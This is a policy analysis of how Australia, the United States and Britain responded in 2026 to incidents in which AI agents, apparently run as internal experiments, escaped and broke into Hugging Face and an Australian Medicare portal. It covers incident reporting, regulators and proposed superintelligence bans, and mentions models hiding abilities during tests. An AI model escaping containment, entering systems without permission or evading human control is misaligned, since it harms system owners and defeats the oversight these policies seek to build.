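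More than two dozen House members from both parties quickly formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose work will include assessing the causes of AI incidents and informing Congress's response. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her version would override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

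Democrats will have a 56-vote majority in the Senate, but most bills need 60 votes to end debate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of the votes in both chambers (290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes), so Democrats would need many Republicans to join them. Democrats also disagree about who should lead, and some incoming committee chairs lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster, since Democrats gained six governorships and now hold 30.

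Political attention can also shift before Congress acts. In November, a scandal over Nvidia's chip sales to China took up much of the political debate about AI. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad, and added seven Southeast Asian companies to a trade blacklist. Existing law partly explains why the government used enforceable powers here but not on frontier safety. Officials could tighten export controls without waiting for Congress, but had no comparable power to make OpenAI report an escaped agent.

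### Britain's speech and its budget

The British government started from a stronger position than the other two because AISI already existed and was well funded. The columnist Parmy Olson called it "the best-funded AI vetting agency in the world" and said it was the only government agency that Anthropic had entrusted with Mythos. Britain therefore didn't have to build a testing body after the summer's incidents, and its main gap was in law.

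On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised in a speech to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute found no power, timetable or obligation in his plans. Without these, the promise is a statement of intent rather than a statutory duty, because ministers still decide when legislation is necessary and nobody can hold them to a date.

The Budget later that month made a more substantial change, adding money for AISI and for cyber and biological defences. The Budget and Prime Minister Andy Burnham's new Cabinet committee show that concern about frontier AI had reached the centre of government. But extra funding does not give the government the power to make a developer hand over a model.

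The usual argument for waiting is that early rules may not fit later technology. This is a reason to postpone detailed standards, but a weaker reason to delay mandatory incident reporting, because the reports would supply the evidence that ministers say they need.

### Words, money and enforceable powers

By the start of December 2026, all three governments had changed their language, but they differed on the other two parts of the test.

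| | Words | Money | Enforceable powers over frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | From relying on existing law to promising mandatory safety duties | A$30 million for its institute predates the incident; a committee wants more | Proposed, with a bill due in 2027 |
| United States | From removing barriers to cyber security and voluntary oversight | Officials told to find grants for detecting software flaws | None new at federal level; bills in Congress |
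| United Kingdom | Greater emphasis on human control and a promise to legislate if necessary | Substantial new funding for testing and defence | None, and no timetable |

Australia moved furthest towards binding rules, and Britain went furthest on spending. The incidents did not lead to a new enforceable duty in any of the three countries within the year. This doesn't prove that the governments failed, because legislation takes time, and the law passed after the Exxon Valdez oil spill also took well over a year. A commitment to a bill and a date is a better sign of progress, and only Australia has made one.

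The comparison gives some support to the idea that a government acts when its own systems are affected, since Australia's portal belonged to the state and Hugging Face is a private company. But other differences could also explain the responses. Australia already planned an AI bill, and strict duties would burden few Australian developers because the leading frontier companies are American. The White House would be regulating companies that it regards as national assets in a race with China. Australia also has something to lose, because ministers want frontier companies to train models there and OpenAI is involved in a large data centre outside Sydney. Three countries are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

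### Correcting neglect or preparing for the last attack

Governments had neglected risks from autonomous agents, and the incidents helped correct that. In 2025, 64 experts told Australian ministers that no regulator was responsible for general-purpose models, but the ministers still chose voluntary guidance. A break-in that did little damage changed their minds about frontier companies, or at least gave them a reason to act. It is much better to learn from a minor incident than from a disaster, and Albanese made this point when he called the direct effects minor but warned of worse effects in other areas.

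The same process can distort priorities. Officials can learn from an incident that one kind of failure is possible, but they learn very little about how likely it is compared with failures that haven't occurred yet. Anyone who plans mainly from recent events will prepare for another cyber incident, since that is what happened in 2026. The American order was almost entirely about cyber security, and Australia's review officially covered arrangements for an "AI-driven cyber incident".

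Some of this emphasis came before the summer's break-ins. On 22 June, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and an attack. The agent had entered the Medicare portal four days earlier, but Australian officials would not learn of it for months. ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) advised leaders that their assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated in months. Officials therefore already saw AI as a cyber problem, and the incidents confirmed that view. They had good grounds for it, since criminals and states attack computer systems every day.

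Biological risks are the best test of whether governments can prepare for more than a repeat of the last incident. No AI-assisted epidemic has occurred, yet Britain's autumn Budget included money for biosecurity. This suggests that officials can fund prevention before a disaster if they have a developed assessment of the risk. The Australian recommendation on crisis plans could have a similar effect if the agencies responsible for pandemics, power cuts and other hazards examine each one properly, because they may find risks unlike the Medicare incident. Merely adding a paragraph on rogue agents to every plan would address only the kind of attack that has already happened.

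The wording of the new reporting duty will matter for the same reason. The Rapid Review proposed reports on AI safety "including but not limited to" misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. A law this broad could reveal a model that gave dangerous biological advice or hid its abilities during a test. A law covering only break-ins would be easier to enforce, because a company and a regulator can usually agree on whether an agent entered a system without permission but may disagree on whether its behaviour was misaligned.

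### The present harms that gained little

The response to the incidents did little for people who suffer discrimination or wrong automated decisions. Australia's six duties would apply to companies that develop the most capable models. An employer that uses an ordinary program to reject job applicants would have no new duty, and neither would the program's maker unless it is a frontier company. In December 2025, ministers dropped the mandatory guardrails meant for such high-risk uses, and the November announcement didn't restore them. The June order in the United States contained no protection against biased decisions or deepfake abuse, and Britain's new money went mostly to testing frontier models and defending against attacks.

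These harms are unlikely to produce a focusing event. When an agent breaks into a government website, there is a clear date, victim and culprit. A rejected applicant, by contrast, rarely knows that an AI system was responsible, or that the same thing happened to thousands of others, and there is no single day on which the harm becomes news. Robodebt, an automated scheme that unlawfully demanded money from Australian welfare recipients, did become a national scandal and led to a royal commission, which reported in 2023. But victims, journalists and lawyers spent years connecting individual cases before the scale of the problem was clear.

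Australia made more progress on present harms that involve online platforms, through a separate bill. On 28 October the lower house passed the bill, which would give platforms, including AI chatbots, a "digital duty of care" towards their users. It covers threats to share intimate images without consent, among other harms. On 24 November the government agreed with the Greens to raise the maximum fine from A$109.2 million to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, and to let users sue, according to VietnamPlus' *Australia siết chặt quản lý AI*. The bill followed years of work on online safety, and the campaign for it didn't depend on the Medicare break-in.

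That timing is evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument. Australian legislators worked on online harms in the same weeks that ministers announced duties for frontier AI, so frontier AI didn't push online harms off the agenda. Other present harms could still have received less attention. Online abuse already had a regulator, a drafted bill and a public campaign, while automated discrimination had few such advantages, and a department busy designing a frontier regulator has less time to create them.

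The parliamentary committee's final report did address some of the neglected subjects, with recommendations on automated decisions by the federal government, labels for AI-generated content, and the monitoring of workers. Ministers had announced their frontier duties before the report, and they have made no comparable promise on these recommendations. New transparency requirements for some automated decisions will begin on 10 December 2026 under an earlier privacy reform. They may help people find out that a computer played a part in a decision, which is a first step towards challenging it.

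## How contradictions between policies weaken a strategy

A government can fail to meet sensible priorities because its own policies conflict. Policy coherence is the degree to which policies support one another across departments, levels of government and time. The OECD took up the idea in its work on foreign aid. A standard example is a rich country that trains farmers in a poor country while subsidising its own farmers, who then undersell the ones it trained. The OECD's 2019 *Recommendation on Policy Coherence for Sustainable Development* asks governments to look for such conflicts across ministries, between national and local authorities, and between short-term and long-term aims.

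### Three ways AI policies can conflict

Departments can work against each other, or each can assume that another is dealing with a problem. In February 2026 the Cabinet Office told an MP that the technology department's own risk register covered scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Ministers have since reorganised the departments, and the technology department no longer exists under that name. Officials may well have moved the register with the staff, but a reorganisation can easily leave no one responsible for a risk.

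Policies from different levels of government can also conflict. If a national and a state legislature both require a company to report AI incidents, but with different deadlines and definitions, its engineers have to describe the same failure twice while they are still trying to fix it. A national government can also leave a gap by canceling a state rule without replacing it.

A new promise may depend on powers that earlier policy never created, or on a rule that another policy is weakening. Companies then can't tell what to prepare for. Suppose a developer could spend £5 million on independent safety tests that a future law might require. If ministers promise the law, drop it and then hint at it again, waiting is cheapest, and a developer that pays early is at a disadvantage to competitors that wait. Even companies willing to follow any stable rule will probably spend less on safety.

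In 2023, Britain proposed to regulate AI without a specific law or regulator because the government wanted flexibility and innovation. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* recounts that its writers, who are lawyers, asked at the time whether this would create uncertainty for businesses, lead to inconsistency, and leave some issues uncovered.

Contradictions can also shift the balance between present harms and catastrophic risks without any minister deciding to shift it. A department can go ahead with a measure it controls alone, but a measure that needs three departments to agree is easy to postpone, however serious the harm it addresses.

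### Mixed signals from British ministers

Britain has tried to improve coordination by giving one minister a wider job. On 20 July 2026, Kanishka Narayan, previously Minister for AI Opportunities, became minister for AI in both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. He now attends Cabinet. *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, by Lynch and Corbett, reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham later admitted he "had to be persuaded" to have an AI minister in Cabinet and was now extremely relieved that he had agreed. This post and the new Cabinet committee give ministers somewhere to settle disputes over AI. However, outsiders may find it harder to see which aim was given less weight when one person is responsible for both promoting and controlling AI.

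Ministers still gave different impressions of whether to expect a new law. In September, First Secretary Louise Haigh told a trade union congress that AI carried "huge risks" without the right guardrails, and that the government had a "solemn duty" to reduce them. Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds said people should have confidence in Britain's safeguards and warned against being "hyperbolic", according to LBC's *Haigh warns of ‘huge risk’ from AI*. Haigh's statement suggests that Britain needs new safeguards and Reynolds's that the existing ones are adequate, though the two don't strictly contradict each other. A company planning its budget couldn't have learned from these statements whether a law was coming.

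Some of the policies are also difficult to combine. In December 2025 a minister told MPs that the government aimed to "balance growth and safety", according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that publishes parliamentary records. The growth policies included an "AI growth lab" that would modify regulations so companies could test new products under supervision. The lab is compatible with safety if regulators watch the trials closely and use what they learn, but it contradicts the safety aim if it relaxes a rule that another department relies on to protect the public.

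In April 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use". This suits a recruitment tool, since a regulator can examine how an employer uses it, but not the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal, because OpenAI was running them as internal experiments. No employer, bank or hospital was using them, so sector regulators would have had no reason to examine them beforehand.

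A dispute over emergency powers exposed a similar problem. Members of the House of Lords proposed amendments to a cyber security bill that would let a minister, as a last resort, order the shutdown of an AI system or data centre that posed a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life. According to Mondaq (2026), the Cabinet Office replied that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing a system. This is a good objection for systems that run abroad, but a British minister could enforce a shutdown order on a data centre in Britain. One of the four guardrails Burnham set out in November is that people must be able to step in when AI goes wrong. His government has rejected one version of that power and hasn't said who in Britain should hold it instead.

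### Ten gaps and five approaches

On 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which scrutinises the business department, listed ten gaps in British law in *Guardrails for growth*. The remedies in the table draw on *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, a summary by the Society for Computers & Law, a lawyers' organisation.

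| Gap in British law | What the committee wants |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harms or risk thresholds | Ministers set them and answer to Parliament |
| No statutory power to obtain models for testing | Meaningful access for independent evaluators |
| No independent check on developers' safety claims | A regulator that can require one |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | Power to pause high-risk training and testing |
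| No compulsory safety evidence before release | Developers of high-risk systems must support their claims, with a new assessment after major changes |
| No compulsory incident reporting | Reports of incidents and near misses |
| No power to stop a dangerous system | Power to delay, prohibit or suspend it |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can undo | Stronger safeguards, and international cooperation on high-risk releases |
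| Weak liability and redress | Clear responsibility along the supply chain |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels for raising concerns |

Developers told the MPs that they wouldn't release unsafe models. But companies set different safety thresholds, and each judges whether its own models meet them. If AISI concluded that a new model could help a novice recreate a virus and the developer disagreed, the developer would decide under present law whether to release it.

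The committee proposes splitting responsibility for that decision. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. Keeping AISI separate may help it learn more, since developers are likely to speak more freely to scientists who can't punish them. But the regulator would need its own technical staff, and AISI already competes for them with companies that pay much better.

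The committee also sets out five approaches and expects Britain may need all of them: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies for individuals, criminal offences for misusing models, and an international convention. It warns that each has limits on its own. For example, targeted rules can't cover unforeseen risks, and a criminal offence for misuse wouldn't cover an agent that attacks without instructions.

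Five sets of rules could also produce new contradictions. If a criminal used a downloadable model to defraud pensioners, its developer might have broken a targeted rule, failed in its duty to prevent harm and become liable to compensate the victims, and each of these would have a different test. The committee therefore asks the government for a strategy that explains how existing, proposed and new laws will work together. As part of that strategy, it wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session.

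*Guardrails for growth* argues that safety and growth support each other, because people and businesses will only adopt AI they trust. In a June 2026 debate, a member of the House of Lords made a similar argument and quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

The committee calculates from OECD estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That figure assumes AI adds 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, the top of the estimated range. The bottom, 0.4 points, would give less than a third as much. The £400 billion is also the gain from AI as a whole, not just the part that depends on safeguards. The argument about trust is plausible, but these figures are not evidence for or against it.

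### A report that starts from rights

Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, had asked whether British law protects people's rights when others use AI on them. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concentrates on equality, privacy and the right to a remedy. Its examples are mostly present harms, including deepfake sexual images of women and girls, profiling that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic prisoners, and software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause.

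The committee calls the law on AI "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some AI harms, but no body coordinates them, so a person who is harmed can find that nobody is able to help. The committee also thinks large developers are too free to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to spot a fault. For instance, a housing association that rents a screening tool might have to answer for the tool's bias without being able to see how it works.

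*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) describes the committee's AI Bill. Shopping assistants and other low-risk systems would face light requirements, while systems that put human rights at high risk would need approval before anyone could supply or deploy them. Everyone in a high-risk system's supply chain would have to check for harm and prevent it, according to their role. Organisations whose systems significantly affect people would have to disclose that they use AI and for what purpose.

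The bill would also ban some uses of AI, such as inferring people's emotions or influencing them subliminally. The committee includes in these bans very powerful systems, such as superintelligence, that risk widespread and very serious harm and could evade human control. Although its inquiry focused on discrimination, privacy and redress, the committee also addressed one of the most extreme catastrophic risks, treating it as a threat to human rights like the others.

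The two committees would cover many of the same harms, but with different strength.

| Harm | Business committee | Human rights committee |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and wrong automated decisions | Digital rights and better routes to redress | Central to the report: disclosure, explanation, prior approval of high-risk systems |
| Deepfake sexual images | Criminal offences for harmful misuse | Named as a harm, with more responsibility for developers |
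| Face recognition and profiling | Not among the ten gaps | Bans on inappropriate uses |
| Help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | Access to models, independent checks, power to block release | Prior approval if the risk to human rights is high |
| Agents that escape during internal tests | Controls on training and containment, reports of near misses | Duties during development, with approval needed before supply or deployment |
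| Superintelligence | Power to pause training, and an international convention | A ban on systems able to evade human control |

A government that adopted only the business committee's plan would be better prepared for an escaped AI agent than for an unfair police camera. If it adopted only the human rights committee's plan, people rejected by an AI system would be much better protected, but a regulator might have little power over a developer's experiments before the developer supplied or deployed anything.

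Each committee wants a new regulator, so adopting both plans unchanged would create two regulators with overlapping powers. The human rights committee's regulator would oversee AI in every sector, test systems before they reach the market and withdraw dangerous ones. The business committee's regulator could also demand checks on a model and prohibit its deployment. A developer might then have to satisfy two different sets of standards for the same model. Parliament could avoid this by creating one regulator with separate teams for frontier models and everyday uses, though the teams would compete for the same budget.

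The committees' recommendations on AISI are easier to combine. The human rights committee wants to put the institute on a statutory footing, and the business committee wants a separate regulator. Parliament could do both by giving AISI a legal right to test models and giving the regulator the power to act on the results.

Ministers missed the 14 November deadline for replying to the human rights report. In their eventual response, they did not commit to an AI bill, an oversight body or a statutory AISI, and said they would keep the present framework under review, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. Weeks earlier, in his speech of 12 October, Narayan had said that the government would legislate wherever necessary.

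Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree that developers should report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work, yet British law requires neither. Britain has also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI but hasn't ratified it. Other governments might reasonably ask why they should accept obligations Britain hasn't imposed at home. The business committee wants ministers to publish their aims for the G20 presidency within three months, and says negotiating abroad must not delay safeguards in Britain.

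### Whether Britain has already banned superintelligence

At the Labour Party conference in the autumn of 2026, Narayan claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. According to Breese, he argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that its copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore wasn't going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

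John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Copyright law restricts the text and images that a developer may copy for training, and licences for very large collections are expensive. But a developer may lawfully train on material it owns or has licensed, so a company that licensed every book in its training data could build a very dangerous model without breaking copyright law. Copying without permission is also unlikely to be a crime, and copyright owners usually have to enforce their rights by suing.

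The law is weaker still against models trained abroad. Gregor Schmid of the law firm Taylor Wessing pointed to Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty dropped its claim that Stability had copied its pictures to train the model after accepting that there was no evidence of training in Britain. Since the leading AI companies are mostly American and Chinese, a restriction on training in Britain would barely affect the companies most likely to build superintelligence.

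Narayan's point about infrastructure conflicts with his government's growth policy. No law keeps data centres scarce, and ministers want to expand the industry that needs them. They have put almost £500 million into a sovereign AI unit to build and scale AI capabilities in Britain. If this policy succeeds, a lack of infrastructure will become a weaker barrier to superintelligence. Copyright law poses the same difficulty, because a future government that relaxed it to help AI companies would also remove a supposed safeguard against superintelligence, perhaps without noticing.

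Labour MP Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, introduced a bill in September that would explicitly ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the non-profit ControlAI, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can displace or get around the human authorities responsible. The government would also monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources that could contribute to such a system.

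This definition avoids arguments about how intelligent a machine is, but officials would struggle to apply it. They may not be able to show that a system can defeat human authorities until it has done so. The practical effect would therefore depend mostly on the precursors. If these included advanced chips and large data centres, one part of government might restrict what another was subsidising.

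The House of Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for Friday 13 November, according to Mondaq. MPs often consider bills from individual members on Fridays, and a single objection can block a bill they haven't had time to debate. Ministers didn't back the bill, and their later reply to the human rights committee gave the bill's supporters little hope that the government would adopt the idea.

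### Depending on other countries' models

Even a clearer British law would have limited reach, because companies based in the United States and China develop most of the world's advanced models. AISI's experience in 2026 shows how quickly foreign decisions can affect a national strategy.

AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models and found ways around Fable's safeguards. In a House of Lords exchange on AI and national security, a member noted that both models had become unavailable worldwide, including in the United States. The minister replied that the government was in touch with Washington and monitoring the situation closely. In September, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, and the Trump administration asked developers to hold back other new models. But by October, AISI was again testing major US models before release.

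The interruption was short, but nothing in British law prevents another. During such a gap, ministers have to rely on the developer's own account of its model or wait until the model is available to the public. According to 10 Downing Street, Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, so a future break in access could affect them too.

A statutory right of access would help, but it would have limits. Parliament could forbid a company to sell a model in Britain until AISI had tested it, but the company might then stay out of the British market. British hospitals would lose a useful tool, while criminals elsewhere would still have it. The US government could also forbid the company to share the model. This kind of law would be much stronger as part of an international agreement, because few companies would give up the markets of many countries at once.

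Chinese developers pose a different problem because they increasingly publish open-weight models. AISI can test these models without permission, since anyone can download them. But it usually can't start until they are published, when a bad result can no longer keep them out of circulation.

Britain relies on foreign companies for AI to use as well as AI to test. In July 2026 a committee of MPs warned that British scientists could lose access to key technologies "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*. The previous Conservative government had a framework for deciding which technologies Britain should own, which it should develop with others, and which it only needed access to. Labour hasn't referred to this framework in any of its publications, so a university planning a five-year project can't tell whether it still applies.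 Britain also has no list of countries it would cooperate with.

Building more models at home would make Britain less dependent on foreign ones, but the country is unlikely to match the leading developers. The sovereign AI unit's funding is less than 1% of the $109 billion that American AI companies raised from private investors in 2024.

### Divisions in Washington

For most of 2025 the Trump administration was united in favour of deregulation. The Business Times' *Which AI camp has Trump’s ear now?* describes a later split between "accelerationists", who still want light regulation, and people worried about security.

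This division probably explains some of the contradictions of 2026. The president's June order gave CAISI no role in its classified test of models' cyber abilities, although the centre already had testing agreements with the five largest American developers. Developers might therefore have to deal with two voluntary government testing schemes, while no agency could stop a dangerous release. In September Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax", LBC reported, but later that month he signed an accord with technology companies on controlling the risks.

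The request to keep new models from AISI may also have undermined American security. AISI had already found weaknesses in an American model's safeguards, and it is much better funded than CAISI. By delaying AISI's tests, American officials may have delayed the discovery of the flaws that worried them.

### Federal law and state law

American politicians also disagree about which level of government should regulate AI. Under federal pre-emption, Congress passes a law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Companies with customers in every state would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. Defenders of state laws reply that Congress hasn't passed a law on frontier safety, so overriding the states would leave no binding rules on it.

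The ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the House of Representatives approved in 2025 would have blocked state safety rules without creating national ones to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law, so these laws generally remain in force unless a court or Congress intervenes. A developer in California has to comply with the state's frontier safety law while federal lawyers may be looking for ways to overturn it. The developer may decide to do the minimum until the dispute is over.

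Congress could make a national standard a floor or a ceiling. With a floor, every developer must meet the federal standard, and states may add stricter rules. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed something close to this, which would override only weaker state laws. Companies would still face several sets of requirements. A ceiling would give them a single set by barring stricter state rules, but states could then not respond to a new danger when Congress was slow to act.

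The wording of a pre-emption clause could also change the balance between present harms and catastrophic risks. State laws cover both frontier safety, as in California, and mental health chatbots, as in Utah. If Congress wrote new rules for frontier models but overrode state laws on "artificial intelligence" in general, it might strengthen protection against catastrophe while removing protection from people already harmed by chatbots. A clause limited to the risks that the federal law regulates would avoid this.

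### When separate rules work better

A consistent strategy isn't necessarily a good one. The Trump administration's approach was most consistent in 2025, when it removed federal duties concerning both present harms and catastrophic risks. Some contradictions in 2026 arose because part of the government had started to take a neglected danger seriously.

Making policies fully consistent also takes time. In *AI & Human Rights*, an analysis for the British law firm Brabners, Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026) point out that an AI Act would take a while to draft and implement, so it couldn't deal with the immediate risks by itself. They add that developers keep updating AI systems after release, which makes it difficult to write a law that treats each system as a finished product. The human rights committee's plan partly addresses this by putting broad principles in the statute and leaving details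 to codes of practice, which officials can change faster.

Sector regulators may also understand present harms better than a central body would. Ludlam and her colleagues worry that such a body would apply one standard everywhere and lack specialist knowledge of fields as different as health care and legal services. These fields face different harms, such as a medical system's error that can injure a patient within minutes or a contract error that may cost money years later. In 2024 a different group of MPs concluded that regulating AI sector by sector was the right approach, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*.

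Regulators that are ready to use existing law can act quickly on AI without a new AI law. When Meta launched its Muse AI agent in Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority reminded businesses that consumer law applies to AI products. Meta changed its terms to make them fairer to British consumers, according to Society for Computers & Law. Regulators for data, finance and communications issued their own statements through a joint forum.

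Some overlap between regulators is also useful. If a data protection regulator misses that a lending system treats women unfairly, a financial regulator may still catch it. With a single central regulator, a weakness in its checks would affect every sector.

These advantages are greatest when a known company sells a product to people whom an existing regulator protects. They are much smaller when an AI agent has escaped, or when someone never learns that her rejection was automated. Sophie Sheldon, a lawyer at Simmons & Simmons, said the human rights committee's report supported those who think Britain's "patchwork of sector-specific regulators" is struggling to keep up, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

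A government could leave most everyday uses of AI to sector regulators and settle only a few questions centrally: who may examine a frontier model before release, who can stop it, and who receives reports when it fails. Health and financial regulators can reasonably set different standards of accuracy, but both need to know whom to contact when the same model fails in a hospital and a bank.

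## How slow delivery changes the balance

Delivery lag is the time between a government's promise of a measure and the day it takes effect. Some of that time is useful, because companies have to change their products and regulators have to hire staff. But some measures take much longer than others, so a government that promises to act on both present harms and catastrophic risks may act on only one of them for several years, even if it never chose between them.

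### Where measures get stuck

Most laws go through six stages, and each can stall for different reasons.

| Stage | What has to happen | What often stalls it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Ministers commit to a measure | Wording without a date or firm content | Britain's 2024 promise to "seek to establish" a law on powerful models |
| Consultation | Officials publish proposals and invite replies | An unsettled dispute about a related subject | British talks on AI and copyright |
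| Bill | Lawyers draft it and ministers find time for it | Other bills with stronger support | No AI bill in Britain's programme of May 2026 |
| Passage | Legislators debate, amend and vote | Crowded agendas and party disputes | AI bills waiting for a vote in the US House |
| Standards and staffing | Experts write technical rules and regulators recruit | Slow agreement, low pay, frozen budgets | The EU's unfinished standards for high-risk AI |
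| Enforcement | A regulator investigates and penalises | Grace periods and late powers | A one-year gap between the EU's duties on general-purpose models and its power to fine |

Getting bills passed is often difficult in the United States. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. One would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and accept outside audits. Bills that haven't passed when a Congress ends in January lapse, and their supporters have to reintroduce them.

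A law that has passed can still stall for lack of money. The budget of Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, has been frozen for more than a decade, according to *The upcoming King’s Speech*, a March 2026 opinion article in Computer Weekly. If Parliament gave it new duties on biased algorithms, the commission would have to take staff from its other work.

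Governments can skip several of these stages when they spend money instead of making law. British ministers set up AISI in 2023 without an act of Parliament. Frontier testing can therefore start sooner than protection against unfair decisions. A few dozen specialists can begin testing as soon as they have funds and a model, but protecting job applicants or benefit claimants usually means placing legal duties on thousands of organisations.

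### Britain's missing frontier bill

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for Parliament, the new Labour government promised to seek a law that would "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". Nine days later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government remained "committed to bringing forward AI legislation", according to PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025). The promise was fairly narrow, covering the companies that build frontier models rather than every business that uses AI.

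The bill then stalled at the consultation stage. A draft was expected by the end of 2024, according to Computer Weekly, but none appeared. In January 2025 ministers agreed with a parliamentary committee that AI needed its own legislation and said they would "shortly" consult on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Fourteen months later they had still not opened a consultation.

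By then, ministers had stopped giving dates. In November 2025 a peer asked when the consultation and the bill would arrive, and the minister, Baroness Lloyd, wouldn't confirm the timing of either (Parallel Parliament, 2025). When another peer asked about a law on AI and copyright, she said it would be premature to decide on one before talks with the creative industries had finished. *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill* (Hersey, 2025) reported that the technology secretary told MPs in December that she didn't expect an overarching AI bill in the next session. She preferred laws on particular problems, such as protecting children online. In January 2026, when an MP asked about the bill's timetable, Narayan said that the government "does not speculate" about future sessions.

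The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 confirmed that there would be no AI bill. It announced 37 bills and draft bills, according to New Law Journal. The Prime Minister's Office's briefing notes, *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), begin with the nationalisation of steel and a northern railway. AI appeared only "in the margins of other proposals", according to law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *King's Speech 2026* (2026). The main proposal that covered AI was the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test new products, including AI, under controlled conditions.

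A shortage of parliamentary time doesn't fully explain the delay. The day after the speech, a minister told the Lords that Parliament had passed more than 60 bills in the previous session, according to Parallel Parliament's *King's Speech* (2026). An AI bill could have been one of them if ministers had made it a high enough priority.

In June 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Harper asked why the government had dropped its commitment. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd replied that ministers preferred to regulate AI at the point of use because it is a general-purpose technology and existing regulators understand the risks in their own sectors. Ministers had asked 19 regulators in January to publish plans for safe AI innovation. She also pointed out that the Online Safety Act and data protection law already cover some uses of AI.

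This is a reasonable case against one law for every use of AI, which Harper had asked about. It is a much weaker case against the bill ministers promised in 2024, because sector regulators can't order tests of a frontier model before release. Baroness Lloyd said that "most" AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, so ministers could still make an exception for frontier developers without changing their general approach.

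Some peers argued that Britain had gained by waiting. One told the Lords in November 2025 that the EU's AI Act had contributed to a 20% fall in the number of new AI companies and could cost a business up to €500,000 a year for a high-risk system. He gave no source for either figure. The expected cost might have deterred companies, but the Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply, so nobody had measured the cost of complying with them.

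The incidents of 2026 revived the question. In a September letter, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether he was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Mondaq doesn't expect another King's Speech before late 2027. If ministers announced a bill then and Parliament took a year to pass it, the law would arrive more than four years after the promise, and staffing a regulator would take more time. The calendar makes this delay likely, but ministers could avoid it by introducing a bill between King's Speeches.

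Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said that waiting for the G20 summit in November 2027 would be too slow, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). On the timetable above, Britain's own frontier bill would only just have started going through Parliament by then.

### A power added to another bill

On 19 October 2026, a week after Narayan promised to legislate wherever necessary, the government proposed an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services. This was a partial shortcut, because the bill was already in the House of Lords. Detailed rules and a consultation with industry would come later, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

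Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the new powers as broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refuse. Miller, in *Cyber security*, instead focuses on a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what that clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

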